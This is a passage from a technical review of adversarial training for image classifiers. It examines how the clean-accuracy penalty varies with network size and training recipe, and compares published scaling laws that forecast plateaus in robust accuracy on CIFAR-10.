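| | ViT-B, CS | about 81.7 | 76.3 | about 5.4 | 30 |

The accuracy penalty shrinks as networks grow in every family except XCiT. It falls by about four points in ResNets but by only 0.9 to 1.8 in ConvNeXts and ViTs. Singh and colleagues' accuracies come from the 5,000 RobustBench images, which leaves each penalty uncertain by roughly half a point, so a drop of 1.5 points is only moderately strong evidence that the penalty shrinks with size.

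### EfficientNet-L1: a small penalty with several causes

The fall from 7.1 points in ResNet-50 to 1.9 in EfficientNet-L1 is the strongest evidence that scale can shrink the penalty. Xie and colleagues trained both robust networks against one-step attacks and used the same recipe for the standard L1 as for the robust one. The ResNet-50 pair is less well matched, because the standard network, with a reported accuracy of 76.8%, uses ReLU and the robust one uses SiLU. With ReLU in both, the penalty is 8.0 points.

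The training recipes also differ between the two pairs. ResNet-50 had 100 epochs of plain training, while L1 had 200 epochs, stronger augmentation, random dropping of units and whole blocks, early stopping and averaged weights. These changes raised the robust L1's clean accuracy from 80.5% to 82.2%. Xie and colleagues don't report how much they helped its standard twin, but if they didn't lower the twin's accuracy, L1's penalty under the plain recipe would have been at most 3.6 points, still only about half of ResNet-50's.

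A poorly trained twin can't explain L1's smaller penalty either. The twin would have to reach 89.3% for L1's penalty to equal ResNet-50's 7.1 points. The best normally trained ConvNeXt in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which also used ImageNet-21k data, reached 86.6%. Measured against that model, L1's penalty would be only 4.4 points.

The training attack matters more. Adding a second attack step lowered the clean accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T by 1.9 points, and a similar drop would double L1's penalty to 3.8 points. The same change lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' ReLU ResNet-50 by only 0.1 points, so the effect on L1 is hard to guess.

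L1 therefore shows that a robust network can have a small penalty, but not that size is the reason. EfficientNet also has a different design, found by automated search, and takes larger images as it grows. A smaller EfficientNet with a twin trained the same way would help separate these causes, but Xie and colleagues report a twin only for L1.

### Deeper ResNets

ResNets are a cleaner test of size because the deeper versions mostly repeat the same blocks. In Liu and colleagues' results, the penalty falls from 9.8 points at 50 layers to 5.8 at 152. Xie and colleagues' robust ResNet-152 with SiLU has 73.9% clean accuracy. They don't report its standard twin's accuracy, but Xie and Yuille's normally trained ResNet-152 reached 78.9%, which would make the penalty about 5.0 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50.

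The penalty also fell with depth in Xie and Yuille's networks at the much larger radius of 16/255, by 2.8 points between 152 and 338 layers. At 638 layers it would be about 12 points if the added depth did not further improve the accuracy of normally trained networks.

These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of depth, because the normally trained ResNets used old training recipes. Liu and colleagues' normally trained Wide-ResNet-50 is only slightly larger than their ResNet-152 but reached 81.5%, 3.3 points more, probably because it used a newer recipe. The Wide-ResNet-50 also has the largest penalty among their ResNets, at 11.4 points. If a modern recipe raised the normally trained ResNet-152 to 82.2% without improving ResNet-50, their penalties would be equal, but if it improved both equally, ResNet-152's penalty would still be four points smaller.

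A large parameter count does not guarantee a small penalty. VGG13, an older convolutional network, has more than 120 million parameters, most of them in its final layers. Liu and colleagues' normally trained version reached 69.6% accuracy, and Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained version reached 49.1%, a difference of 20.5 points. The two versions come from different groups, but differences in their training recipes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

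### XCiT and the strength of the training attack

The XCiT family is the main evidence against the accuracy penalty shrinking as models grow. Debenedetti and colleagues trained standard twins of the three models for 100 epochs and concluded that adversarial training lowers these transformers' clean accuracy by roughly 10%. The penalties are 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points, so quadrupling the number of parameters did not reduce the penalty.

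However, XCiT-L was trained against two attack steps and the smaller networks against one. If the second step reduced XCiT-L's clean accuracy as much as it reduced ConvNeXt-T's, XCiT-L's penalty with one step would be about 7.0 points, and the penalty would decline slightly with model size across the family. Debenedetti and colleagues report only robust accuracy for the one-step XCiT-L, so its penalty can't be calculated from the published results.

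In Xie and Yuille's experiments, the penalty depended heavily on the training attack. Reducing the attack from 30 steps to 5 raised ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 62.1% to 66.9% but lowered its robust accuracy from 42.2% to 37.8%. This cut the penalty by 4.8 points, more than adding 186 layers did. Training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images gave 78.0% clean accuracy and a penalty of only 0.9 points, but that network's robust accuracy was 20.9%, so a small penalty means little unless the network is also robust.

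Some changes reduce the penalty without this exchange. Xie and Yuille trained on the same mixture but replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately, and reached 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% robust accuracy. Training on adversarial images alone with batch normalisation gave 62.3% and 39.2%. Normal training reaches similar accuracy with either kind of normalisation, so group normalisation probably cut the penalty by about five points at the same network depth.

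### How a weak twin hides the penalty

Liu and colleagues' ViT-B has a penalty of just 2.4 points, mostly because its standard twin is weak. The normally trained ViT-B reached 75.8%, no better than their ResNet-50, and the larger ViT-L reached only 75.2%. The same ViT-B architecture reached 83.6% after learning to fill in hidden parts of images, and 84.6% after training on ImageNet-21k. Compared with these two models, the penalty is 10.2 or 11.2 points.

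A poorly trained standard model can even make the accuracy penalty negative. Rebuffi and colleagues' robust ViT-B has 76.6% clean accuracy, 0.8 points more than Liu and colleagues' normally trained ViT-B. Vision transformers need a careful training recipe to learn well from ImageNet-1k alone, and the normally trained model did not have one, so adversarial training at 4/255 almost certainly did not improve the classifier.

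The same problem may affect the finding in *RobustART* (Tang and colleagues, 2021) that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy less in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues point out that *RobustART* used similar training settings for all its architectures, which lowered their performance. If those settings suited normally trained transformers worst, the transformers' penalties would look too small. But the difference could also be real, since it also appears with Singh and colleagues' better-trained twins, where the penalty is about 5.4 points for ViT-B and 6.7 for ConvNeXt-B.

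Adversarial training at very small radii can improve clean accuracy. *RobustART* trained networks on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, using a radius of 0.5/255 for ViT-B. This raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks.

### The same recipe or the best recipe for each

The best training recipe for one network can be poor for its twin, so using the same recipe for both can make the comparison unfair. Debenedetti and colleagues trained four architectures normally and adversarially, with both light and heavy data augmentation. The table gives the accuracy penalties in percentage points.

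| Network | Light recipe for both | Heavy recipe for both | Better recipe for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 6.6 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| DeiT-S | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | Adversarial training failed | 8.2 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 10.7 |

In all four architectures, standard training worked better with heavy augmentation, while adversarial training worked better with light augmentation. Using the light recipe for both therefore gives the smallest penalty, partly because it makes the standard twin less accurate. The last column is closer to what someone gives up by choosing a robust network, since the alternative would be a well-trained standard one.

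The penalty is larger still when measured against published accuracies. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports 82.1% for the normally trained ConvNeXt-T, which raises the penalty for Debenedetti and colleagues' robust network from 6.1 points to 10.5. The choice of twin thus changes the penalty by 4.4 points, more than the difference in penalty between any two ConvNeXts in the table of matched pairs.

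The robust network's training recipe matters just as much. Mo and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ViT-B from 62.3% to 69.1% with two changes to a ten-epoch training procedure. This reduced the accuracy penalty by 6.8 points relative to any fixed standard twin, and robust accuracy also rose.

The penalty also falls less steeply with size when training is longer. After 50 epochs with two attack steps, the penalty was 11.8 points for Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem and 7.3 for ConvNeXt-B. After 300 epochs for ConvNeXt-T and 250 for ConvNeXt-B, the penalties were 8.2 and 6.7. The larger network's advantage shrank from 4.5 points to 1.5, so the benefit of size can look much larger after short training than after long training.

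Singh and colleagues' twins are well matched, because each robust network started from its own twin. But they had trained the twins' new stems only briefly, which left ConvNeXt-T 0.5 points and ConvNeXt-B 0.8 points less accurate than the original versions with patch stems. Using those original versions as twins raises the penalties to 8.7 points for ConvNeXt-T and 7.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, and the drop with size becomes 1.2 points.

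### Test images, resolution and saved versions

Comparing accuracies from different test samples can add about a point of error. Liu and colleagues' robust ConvNeXt-B has 77.1% clean accuracy in their own results but 76.0% in Singh and colleagues' retest on the RobustBench images. Subtracting the second figure from its standard twin's 83.8% would give a penalty of 7.8 points instead of 6.7. Liu and colleagues' robust Swin-L has 78.9% in the RobustBench comparison but 79.7% on the 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

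Image size has a similar effect. Testing the robust ConvNeXt-T at 288 pixels instead of 224 raised its clean accuracy by about two points. Comparing that result with a standard twin tested at 224 would reduce the measured penalty from 8.2 points to 6.1, but the twin would probably also improve at 288.

The choice of checkpoint may also slightly enlarge the penalty. Singh and colleagues kept the most accurate checkpoint of each standard twin whose stem they had retrained, but the most robust checkpoint of each adversarially trained network. An earlier or later checkpoint of a robust network might have had higher clean accuracy and lower robustness.

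Liu and colleagues also tested both networks in each pair on other versions of the test set. ImageNet-Real keeps the validation images but corrects their labels, allowing several for one image. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new images. The penalties are in points:

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 9.8 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
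| ImageNet-Real | 8.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

The ResNet penalty falls by three to four points on all three sets, so the choice of test images doesn't explain that trend. The ConvNeXt penalty also falls from S to L on each set, but on ImageNet-V2 it falls by 0.7 points, which is small for a sample of 10,000. With corrected labels, the ConvNeXt penalties are about two points smaller, so some of the apparent loss on the original set comes from images where the robust network gave a reasonable answer that didn't match the single official label.

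### Fewer points lost, but the same share of errors

Even when the penalty shrinks, adversarial training may be causing as large a proportional increase in errors as before. If *E* is the twin's error rate and adversarial training multiplies it by *r*, then

$$\text{penalty} = (r-1)\,E$$

If *r* is fixed, a better architecture or a larger network lowers *E*, and the penalty falls in proportion. The penalty therefore remains the same fraction of the twin's error.

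From XCiT-S to XCiT-M, the two measures move in opposite directions, with the penalty falling from 8.0 to 7.7 points and the increase in errors rising from 41% to 42%. The conflict is clearer between Liu and colleagues' ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-B has the smaller penalty, 6.7 points against 6.9, but adversarial training raises its errors by 41%, compared with 30% for ResNet-101.

For ConvNeXt, *r* is close to 1.4 at every size. If it had stayed at ConvNeXt-S's value, ConvNeXt-L's penalty would have been 6.6 points instead of the measured 6.2, so about half of the 0.9-point drop from S to L comes from the larger network making fewer errors overall. In the ResNets, *r* falls from 1.41 to 1.27, which accounts for most of the drop in their penalty. EfficientNet-L1 has an *r* of only 1.12.

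The penalty in points gives the number of extra mistakes per hundred images, which is what a user would notice. The ratio is better for testing whether robust and normal accuracy merely rise together, but wrong labels distort it by adding errors that neither network can avoid. With the corrected labels of ImageNet-Real, the robust ConvNeXt-S makes 43% more errors than its standard twin, and the robust ConvNeXt-L makes 34% more, a clearer decline than on the original labels.

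### The missing twins of the web-trained networks

The largest robust networks have no published standard twins trained on the same data and schedule. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports 83.9% clean accuracy for both ViT-H and ViT-g after adversarial training on DataComp-1B and ImageNet-1k. A normally trained ConvNeXt-L reaches 86.6% with the far smaller ImageNet-21k. If standard twins of the two ViTs were at least that accurate, the penalty in clean accuracy would be at least 2.7 points. The penalty would match the 6.2 points lost by Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L if the twins reached 90.1%.

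The penalty is unlikely to shrink from ViT-H to ViT-g. The robust ViT-g is no more accurate on clean images than the robust ViT-H, so any accuracy gained from the extra parameters in normal training would increase the penalty by the same amount. The penalty would shrink only if ViT-g's standard twin were less accurate than ViT-H's.

Extra data may also help both kinds of training about equally. ImageNet-21k raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' normally trained ConvNeXts by 1.4 points for S, 2.0 for B and 2.3 for L. When *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* used the same dataset with a longer schedule, robust ViT-L and ViT-H gained a little over two points each. The architectures differ, but the similar gains suggest that data on this scale does little to narrow the accuracy gap between normal and robust models. The web-trained ViT-H gained nearly seven points over the version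 trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but there is no matching figure for normal training.

Earlier experiments also suggest that more data alone may not remove the penalty. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) compared normal and adversarial training as the training set grew. Given enough data, the adversarially trained classifiers still had lower clean accuracy, as the paper's theory predicts. The networks were much smaller than ViT-g and the tasks were simpler, so these results are weak evidence of how large the remaining penalty would be on ImageNet.

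### An experiment that would decide

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained two networks at each of several widths, one with adversarial training and one without, which is a suitable design for this question. A modern version could use ConvNeXt from T to L, a sevenfold range of parameters, and keep the data, resolution, perturbation radius and number of attack steps the same at every size. Researchers would need to tune the standard and adversarial recipes separately and train both networks until longer training stopped helping. Otherwise, a weak standard network or an undertrained robust one could by itself produce a trend in the accuracy penalty.

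Evaluating on all 50,000 validation images would keep the sampling error small compared with a one-point change in the penalty. Each size would need several training runs, because most of the penalties above come from single pairs. If *r* stayed near 1.4 while the penalty fell, the two accuracies would be rising together. If *r* fell steadily towards 1, larger networks would be removing the loss of accuracy caused by adversarial training itself. Testing every robust network with AutoAttack would show whether any of that improvement came from giving up robustness.

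Repeating the experiment with more images would test whether data has to grow with the network. The most useful addition would be to train standard twins of ViT-H and ViT-g on the same images and schedule. Because the robust versions used two attack steps for most of training, the twins would need about a third as much compute.

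## Scaling laws fitted to adversarial training and the plateaus they predict

Two groups have fitted scaling laws to hundreds of adversarial training runs and used them to forecast the results of much larger ones. Both used WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255. One law predicts robust accuracy from compute, and the other predicts a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images. Neither group trained the same models without adversarial training for comparison, so the laws predict how far robustness can rise but not whether the clean-accuracy penalty shrinks.

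### An exponent of 0.01

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks, one for every combination of these settings:

- four network sizes, from 36 to 266 million parameters
- ReLU or GELU
- the original adversarial objective or TRADES
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps
- 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with averaged weights
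- CIFAR-10 alone, or with one million synthetic images added

They divided the range of training compute into 19 equal bins and took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each. They then fitted a power law to these best runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The fit accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among the best runs (R² = 0.76). The law is easiest to read in ratios because its constant depends on the unit of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. Starting from 60%, accuracy would rise to 61.4% with ten times the compute and 64.3% with a thousand times. Reaching 70% would take (70/60)^100 times the compute, or about five million times.

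That last figure is very uncertain because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce the five million to about 30,000, and one of 0.005 would raise it to about 25 trillion. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute (exponent 0.95), so ten times the compute produced about nine times the emissions.

The formula can't show whether robust accuracy levels off, because it has no upper limit. Its predicted accuracy passes 100% at about 10²² times the compute that gives 60%.

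The evidence for the scaling law is also thin. The runs span about two orders of magnitude of compute, over which the formula rises by less than three points. Debenedetti and colleagues trained each configuration once and give no confidence intervals. Their best network reached 60.14%, when the record was already 71%. They also tried to reproduce a published network that had reached 63.58% with one million synthetic images. Their version reached 59.92%, even after they carefully checked the code and settings. This gap of 3.7 points is larger than the formula's entire rise across the runs.

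The small exponent partly reflects how Debenedetti and colleagues used the compute. Going from one attack step to ten takes about 5.5 times as much compute, the largest network takes 7.4 times as much as the smallest, and 400 epochs take four times as much as 100. Together these account for the whole range of compute, while the supply of images never exceeded about a million. Robust accuracy grew faster with compute when they added the synthetic images. When they trained a separate model to predict robust accuracy from the settings, the three most informative settings were synthetic data, the training objective and the number of parameters.

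### A law for size, data and image quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Almost every image appeared only once in a run, so longer runs also used more data. All runs used TRADES with ten attack steps.

The images came from seven generator settings with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.5. FID measures image quality by comparing the features that a pretrained network finds in generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and at zero the two sets have the same feature statistics.

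The law assumes that the loss has three separate sources that add up:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first term is the loss caused by the network's limited size, and the second is the loss caused by the limited number of images. They shrink toward zero as powers of *N* and *D*, respectively. *E*′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. The same form had already worked for language models.

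Image quality enters through the second and third terms. With the fitted constants, the law is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Lower-quality images raise the floor *E*′ and shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove. For the largest network, trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms of the loss are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. The last is the floor, which makes up more than three-quarters of the total loss of 0.73 and can't be reduced by further scaling with images of that quality.

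Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the constants that don't involve quality to runs on the best images, then fitted the two quality exponents to three other datasets. The law also predicted the losses on two datasets left out of the fit. However, they excluded runs in which networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, which removed 12 of the 40 runs on the best dataset. These small networks had higher losses than the law predicted. Including them changed the constants only slightly and raised *E* from 0.48 to 0.49.

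### How to divide compute between network and images

To find the best use of a fixed budget, Bartoldson and colleagues needed the compute for each combination of *N* and *D*. They found that

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N D$$

was never off by more than 1% in over 9,000 measurements. The usual constant for language models is 6. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine of the difference, because each image takes as much compute as 27 forward passes instead of the usual 3. The ten attack steps take 20 of these, a pass on the clean image takes one, and the loss and weight update take six. This is less than the elevenfold cost of ten-step training under the *K* + 1 rule, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights.

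The rest of the difference comes from convolution, which uses each weight at many positions in an image. In a WideResNet for 32 by 32 images, a weight is used at about 146 positions on average, and each use takes a multiplication and an addition. The product 27 × 146 × 2 is about 7,900, close to the measured constant. The constant is therefore specific to this type of network, image size and training method.

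With compute fixed, doubling the network halves the number of images. The loss is lowest where a small shift of compute in either direction brings no gain, which happens when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Replacing *D* with FLOPs/(7822*N*) and solving for *N*, and then doing the same for *D*, gives

$$N^{*}\propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^{*}\propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

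Since α and β are nearly equal, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. The reported exponents are 0.48 for parameters and 0.52 for images, so with ten times the compute, the network should have about 3.0 times as many parameters and train on about 3.3 times as many images. This result is the most direct support for the view that data must grow with the network.

The exact split of compute between network size and training images matters little near the optimum. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that halving the network's size and adding enough images to keep the same loss takes only about 10% more training compute. This can be worthwhile because the smaller network takes half as much compute to run.

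Even with the best split, the part of the loss above *E*′ falls only as compute to the power −0.12, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of what is left.

### From loss to accuracy

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the runs on their best dataset:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

The line fits those runs with an R² of 0.98, and each drop of 0.01 in the loss adds 0.75 points to the predicted accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under this attack is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

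The next table gives the loss floor and accuracy plateau, calculated from the published constants, at several levels of image quality.

| Images | FID | Lowest possible loss | Plateau in robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.48 | 89.8 |
| Best generator tested | 1.65 | 0.56 | 83.7 |
| Medium quality | 6.79 | 0.67 | 75.8 |
| Low quality | 14.26 | 0.74 | 70.1 |

The predicted plateau near 90% assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images. With the best generator tested, the same law predicts a plateau about six points lower.

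The straight line from loss to accuracy is a weak point in this forecast. It would give 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and an impossible 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. The losses at the plateau are well below the 0.73 that the law gives for the largest fitted run, and the line is untested there.

### Two records as tests of the law

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the law by training new networks at the sizes calculated from it. The previous best network in their comparison, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the law, that network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same compute, they trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%.

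They then trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took about seven times the compute. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. For that size and number of images, the law predicts 73.7% under PGD, or about 72.7% under AutoAttack, which is about one point too low. RobustBench ranks this network first on CIFAR-10, 2.6 points above the best network trained by another group.

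In both runs, Bartoldson and colleagues added one real image for every seven synthetic ones, which departed from the conditions of the fit. The real images may explain why the larger network did slightly better than forecast. A third network trained only on synthetic images, each seen once, and still reached 71.7%.

These tests support using the law to divide compute and to extrapolate a modest distance. They are weak evidence for the plateau it predicts for images of this quality, since the best network is still ten points below it. They also show little about clean accuracy, which was 93.1% in the smaller network and 93.7% in the larger one.

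### Three fits and three different limits

The law above is the second of three approaches that Bartoldson and colleagues tried. The first has no term for image quality. They found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, then fitted simple power laws for how the loss, network size and number of images in these runs changed with compute. On their worst images, the best network size grew with compute to the power 0.73 and the number of images only to the power 0.27. On good images, the exponents were closer to 0.5, so adding images is a better use of compute when the images are good.

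The third approach lets poor images limit the benefit of adding more:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E'$$

Here *Q* and κ are two more fitted constants. As the number of images grows, *B*/*D* shrinks towards zero, but the quality term stays the same. Once *B*/*D* is the smaller term, extra images hardly help. This version could fit all seven datasets at once, including the worst one, which the second approach fitted poorly.

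The table compares the three approaches. All columns except the last are for a generator with an FID of 1.76.

| Approach | Exponents (parameters, images) | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs | Lowest possible loss | The same, perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best runs at each level of compute | 0.56, 0.43 | 0.50 | No limit | – |
| 2: three separate terms | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 3: quality limits data | Change with compute | 0.63 | About 0.62 | 0.52 |

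For the third approach, Bartoldson and colleagues list an *E*′ of 0.55. The quality term adds about 0.07, which more images cannot remove, for a limit of 0.62. This corresponds to an accuracy plateau of about 79%, compared with 84% for the second approach. With perfect images, the third approach's plateau is about 87% instead of 90%.

All three approaches indicate that the earlier record network was too large for its data, but they predict different plateaus, although Bartoldson and colleagues consider the results similar. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the first approach predicts a loss of 0.50, which is lower than the other two allow for the same images at any amount of compute. The corresponding accuracies for the three approaches are 88%, 80% and 79%.

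It is hard to tell from the fitted runs whether there is a floor, because curves with and without one look almost the same over the range the runs cover, which is about three orders of magnitude (2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs). A pure power law that meets the second approach's curve at both ends of this range differs from it by at most about 0.015 in between, or one point of accuracy. When extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the two curves are more than 0.1 apart, or about nine points.

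*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) makes a general version of this objection to scaling laws. It argues that the fitted floor and the fitted shape of the curve are a single degree of freedom, so a fitted irreducible error doesn't measure the real one. On this view, the plateau near 90% follows partly from choosing a formula that contains a floor, and evidence other than the fit would be needed to support it.

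### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90% based on a small study, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute of their best network, and would take 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024 about 3,000 years. The optimal network would have trillions of parameters and train on tens of trillions of images, each only 32 pixels wide.

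Most of this compute would go into the last few percentage points. With perfect images, the published constants give 85.7% at 10²⁵ FLOPs and 88.7% at 10³⁰, so 100,000 times the compute adds three points. The law's prediction never reaches 90%, so the estimate is the compute at which it comes close.

The curve is so flat here that a tiny change in the constants greatly changes the estimate. In the alternative fit that includes the small networks, where *E* is 0.49, reaching the same 88.7% would take thousands of times more compute than 10³⁰. The conclusion that scaling alone is an impractical way to reach human-level robustness is more reliable than the exact number, although it also depends on the floor being real.

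### Why the two laws disagree about compute

The studies give very different answers about the value of extra compute.

| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues (approach 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | At most about 1 million, shown many times | 5 to 100 million, mostly shown once |
| Main uses of extra compute | Attack steps, epochs, larger networks | New images, larger networks |
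| Gain from ten times the compute | 1.4 points at 60% | About 3 points at 71% |
| Compute needed to go from 60% to 70% | 5 million times | 100 to 150 times |
| Plateau | None | 84% with the best generator tested, 90% with perfect images |

The number of distinct training images probably explains most of the disagreement. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts that an infinitely large network trained on one million good images would have a loss of 0.87 and a robust accuracy of about 60%, which is almost exactly what Debenedetti and colleagues' best network achieved. If the law holds for so few images, making their largest networks even larger would have helped little, and training longer on the same images helped much less than adding new ones would have.

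The match is suggestive but partly coincidental. The law was fitted to runs with at least five million images, and Debenedetti and colleagues showed each image many times, which the law doesn't model. The published network that they couldn't reproduce reached 63.58%, above the supposed limit, with one million synthetic images. Some of the low accuracy therefore came from their training setup. Bartoldson and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the learning rate and batch size for different amounts of data before they began.

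For small increases in compute, the two laws are closer than the table suggests. The step from 71.59% to 73.71% took seven times the compute, and Debenedetti and colleagues' exponent would give 73.0% for the same increase. This difference of less than a point is easy to miss in a single step but compounds over many steps.

The exponent of 0.01 therefore describes the effect of adding compute while the dataset stays fixed, and it is a poor guide to the gains possible when researchers can also generate new images.

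### Other scaling laws for robustness

Later work on CIFAR-10 also suggests that data is the main constraint. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) studied certified robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the network's design guarantees that no allowed change to it can alter the answer. The networks were designed to limit how much any change to the input can change the output, so they were not adversarially trained. They were trained on subsets of different sizes, with more epochs on smaller subsets to keep compute equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra compute on the same data helped much less, and its benefit leveled off.

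For comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of 2.4 points from increasing the number of images from 5 to 10 million, and 1.4 points from 50 to 100 million. Prach and Lampert's larger gain per doubling is consistent with their much smaller datasets, but the attacks also differ. Prach and Lampert limit the Euclidean length of the change to 36/255, or 0.14, while Bartoldson and colleagues allow every colour value to change by 8/255, which gives a length of up to 1.7.

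Prach and Lampert also found that their networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. They conclude that capacity isn't currently the bottleneck, though larger networks should help with far more data. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as data grew. The curve flattened only on MNIST, where accuracy was already close to 100%, so their results show no sign of a lower plateau on CIFAR-10.

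*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 existing vision models and finds robustness more strongly associated with model size than with the amount of training data. Ten times the data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate, and ten times the parameters with a 13.4% lower rate. But most of the models had no adversarial training, and they differed in training method and in how carefully their training images were selected. The comparison therefore can't show how an adversarially trained network would respond to more data.

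Studies of text models suggest that adversarial training makes robustness more predictable. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that the robustness of text-search models followed a scaling law after adversarial training but not without it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that larger language models without safety training were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute than smaller ones to reach the same robustness.

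Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger needed about four times the compute. Because each example takes roughly ten times as much compute in the larger model, it needed fewer than half as many examples. This law describes the compute needed to reach a fixed target, so it has no plateau to compare with the one for images.

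*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) had earlier fitted a formula to the adversarial error of Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks as a function of the compute in a forward pass. The formula smoothly joins several power laws, so that the slope can change as scale increases, and adds a constant for the limit of performance. With one change of slope, it has six constants, but Xie and Yuille's depth series has only five networks. A fit to so few points can follow the trend closely without reliably estimating the limit.

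## What causes the predicted plateau, and whether it applies to ImageNet

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues attribute their predicted plateau near 90% to test images they call invalid, because the attack has changed what people see in them. For example, an attack can change a picture of a horse so much that people see a dog. The correct label is still "horse", so a classifier that answers "dog", as people do, is marked wrong.

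### The human study

Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked version of each image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

An image counted as valid if two of these four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

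On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 points lower than for the unaltered versions. If they also labelled correctly all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly despite the attack, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, compared with the scaling law's plateau of 89.8% with perfect training images.

In the published figures, mistakes on invalid images account for 6.3 of the missing 9.5 points, and mistakes on valid images account for the rest. The raters also mislabelled roughly 11% of the 2,629 images before any attack, or about 3 points of the whole test set. The sample contains many hard images because it includes the roughly 630 that the network got wrong without an attack. Invalid images alone therefore suggest a limit of about 93%.

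The invalid images also explain little of the network's current shortfall relative to humans. Removing all 727 of them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 points.

### Whether invalid images explain the plateau

With 10,000 test images, sampling error is only about 0.3 points, but three raters from one research group are too few to show how much people differ. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly, which would give an accuracy of 85.3% on the whole test set.

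A larger problem is that the attack was designed to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack on human vision. Such an attack would probably mislead people more often.

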